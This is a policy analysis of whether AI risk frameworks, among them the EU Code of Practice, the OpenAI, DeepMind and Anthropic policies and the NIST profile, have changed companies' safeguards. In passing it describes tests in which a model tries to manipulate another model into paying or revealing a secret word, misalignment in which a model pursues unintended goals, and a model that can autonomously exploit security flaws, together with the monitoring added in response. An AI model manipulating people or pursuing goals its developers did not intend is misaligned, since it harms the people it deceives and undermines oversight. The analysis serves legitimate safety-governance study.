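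The evidence is mixed on whether other laws would deal better with the removed risks. The EU's new ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent covers one harm from the third draft's optional list. But the AI Act's duties for recruitment software don't apply yet. CDT argues that even when they do, the maker of a recruitment tool may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the underlying model. Civil-society groups added in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that model makers could refuse to share information with such companies about optional risks the model makers hadn't selected.

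Nobody can yet say whether the final list has made models safer. The Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to begin only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A researcher could compare how thoroughly each company tested for manipulation and for discrimination before and after it signed. Meta, which refused to sign, would be a useful comparison.

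### Three companies and one category

In April 2025, a month after the third draft kept manipulation on the EU's compulsory list, OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

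OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm, which its *Preparedness Framework* defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. Under the first version, a model reached the "critical" level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. A model like that could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI describes. The reason is more convincing for the weaker persuasion that models had shown by then.

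OpenAI's published testing changed along with the category. Its safety report for GPT-4.5, in February 2025, included tests in which the model tried to manipulate another model into making a payment or saying a secret word. The report for o3, released just after the change, had no section on such tests. OpenAI may have continued them privately.

The effect on safeguards is less clear. Under the first framework, a persuasion rating of "high" after safeguards would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. None of its models had scored above "medium", so the category had never blocked a release. Removing it might allow a later release that the first framework would have blocked, and the measures that OpenAI offered in its place already existed.

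A framework can also change for reasons unrelated to its categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on X that the same revision dropped a requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). An evaluator who attributed every change in testing to the new categories would wrongly include this one.

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction, and Anthropic stayed in between.

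| Company | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked from 2023, removed in April 2025 | Doesn't meet its definition of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for harmful manipulation added in September 2025 | Its own research on how AI manipulates people |
| Anthropic | Acknowledged as a risk in its October 2024 policy, but without a threshold | Not well enough understood |

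DeepMind added a test for its new category, harmful manipulation, and its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The Code is a plausible alternative to DeepMind's stated reason for adding the category, because Google had signed it less than two months earlier. An internal draft could rule out the Code only if it dated from before November 2024, not just before July 2025, because manipulation had been on the Code's public list from the start.

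All three companies could read the same published taxonomies, many of which list manipulation, but they made three different choices. The existence of those lists therefore can't explain the differences. Each company's own test of what belonged in its framework explains them better. The differences may matter less in Europe, because all three signed the Code and must assess harmful manipulation there whether or not their frameworks list it.

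### When a company's threshold leads to a safeguard

Company frameworks provide some of the best evidence that a harm category can change a safeguard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025 but applied stricter safeguards only to Opus 4, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its threshold for help with CBRN weapons. These safeguards included filters for dangerous questions about such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

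This is close to an ideal comparison, because the two models had the same developer, managers and release date. Opus 4 was also more capable, so Anthropic might have protected it better even without a written policy. But the threshold is the most likely reason Anthropic protected the two models differently.

Anthropic loosely modelled this policy's safety levels on a published classification, the US government's biosafety levels, which sort laboratory work by the precautions it needs. The biosafety levels are defined by the action they call for, like the SSVC labels in software security, and aren't a list of harms.

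When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the "critical" level, according to the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The post also notes that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A dangerous model with modest cyber skills might therefore not trigger those safeguards.

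On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model "critical" for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. It believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards before release.

The order of events makes it harder to attribute the new monitoring to the category. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by mid-August OpenAI was already rewriting the framework and had new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. The monitoring therefore preceded the formal rating, but OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach the critical level, so it could have been preparing for the rating. The Hugging Face breach is a strong rival explanation, since a serious security incident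 might have led to more monitoring under any framework. Plans dated before the breach would help to separate the two explanations.

If the threshold did influence OpenAI, it mainly determined when the company had to strengthen its safeguards, leaving the company to work out which ones to use.

### NIST's twelve risks

The generative AI profile (AI 600-1), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, gives users more guidance on what to do. It lists twelve risks, including CBRN information, data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property, and links them to more than 200 suggested actions. For "confabulation", in which a model confidently presents false information, one suggested action is to check the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during use.

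Like the air traffic catalogue, the profile lets users look up a response to a risk they have identified. But few organisations could carry out 200 actions, so users still have to decide which ones matter most.

No published study appears to show that an organisation chose different safeguards because of the profile. Its influence is also hard to separate from existing practice. NIST consulted a public working group that included people from industry, and leading AI companies were already doing much of what the profile recommends, such as having testers attack a model before release. A company that cites the profile and tests its models this way may not have changed its practices in response.

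Texas has given companies a reason to adopt NIST's profile. Under the state's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the profile or another recognised framework. This may lead companies to change their safeguards, or only to document how their existing safeguards match NIST's headings.

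Actions that were rare before July 2024 would provide a better test. For example, the profile recommends documenting a model's expected environmental impact when making design decisions, which few AI companies did at the time. Researchers could look for companies that began doing this afterwards and ask for the internal proposal behind the change. If the proposal cited the profile, and similar companies that didn't use the profile made no such change, that would be good evidence that the profile had changed a decision.
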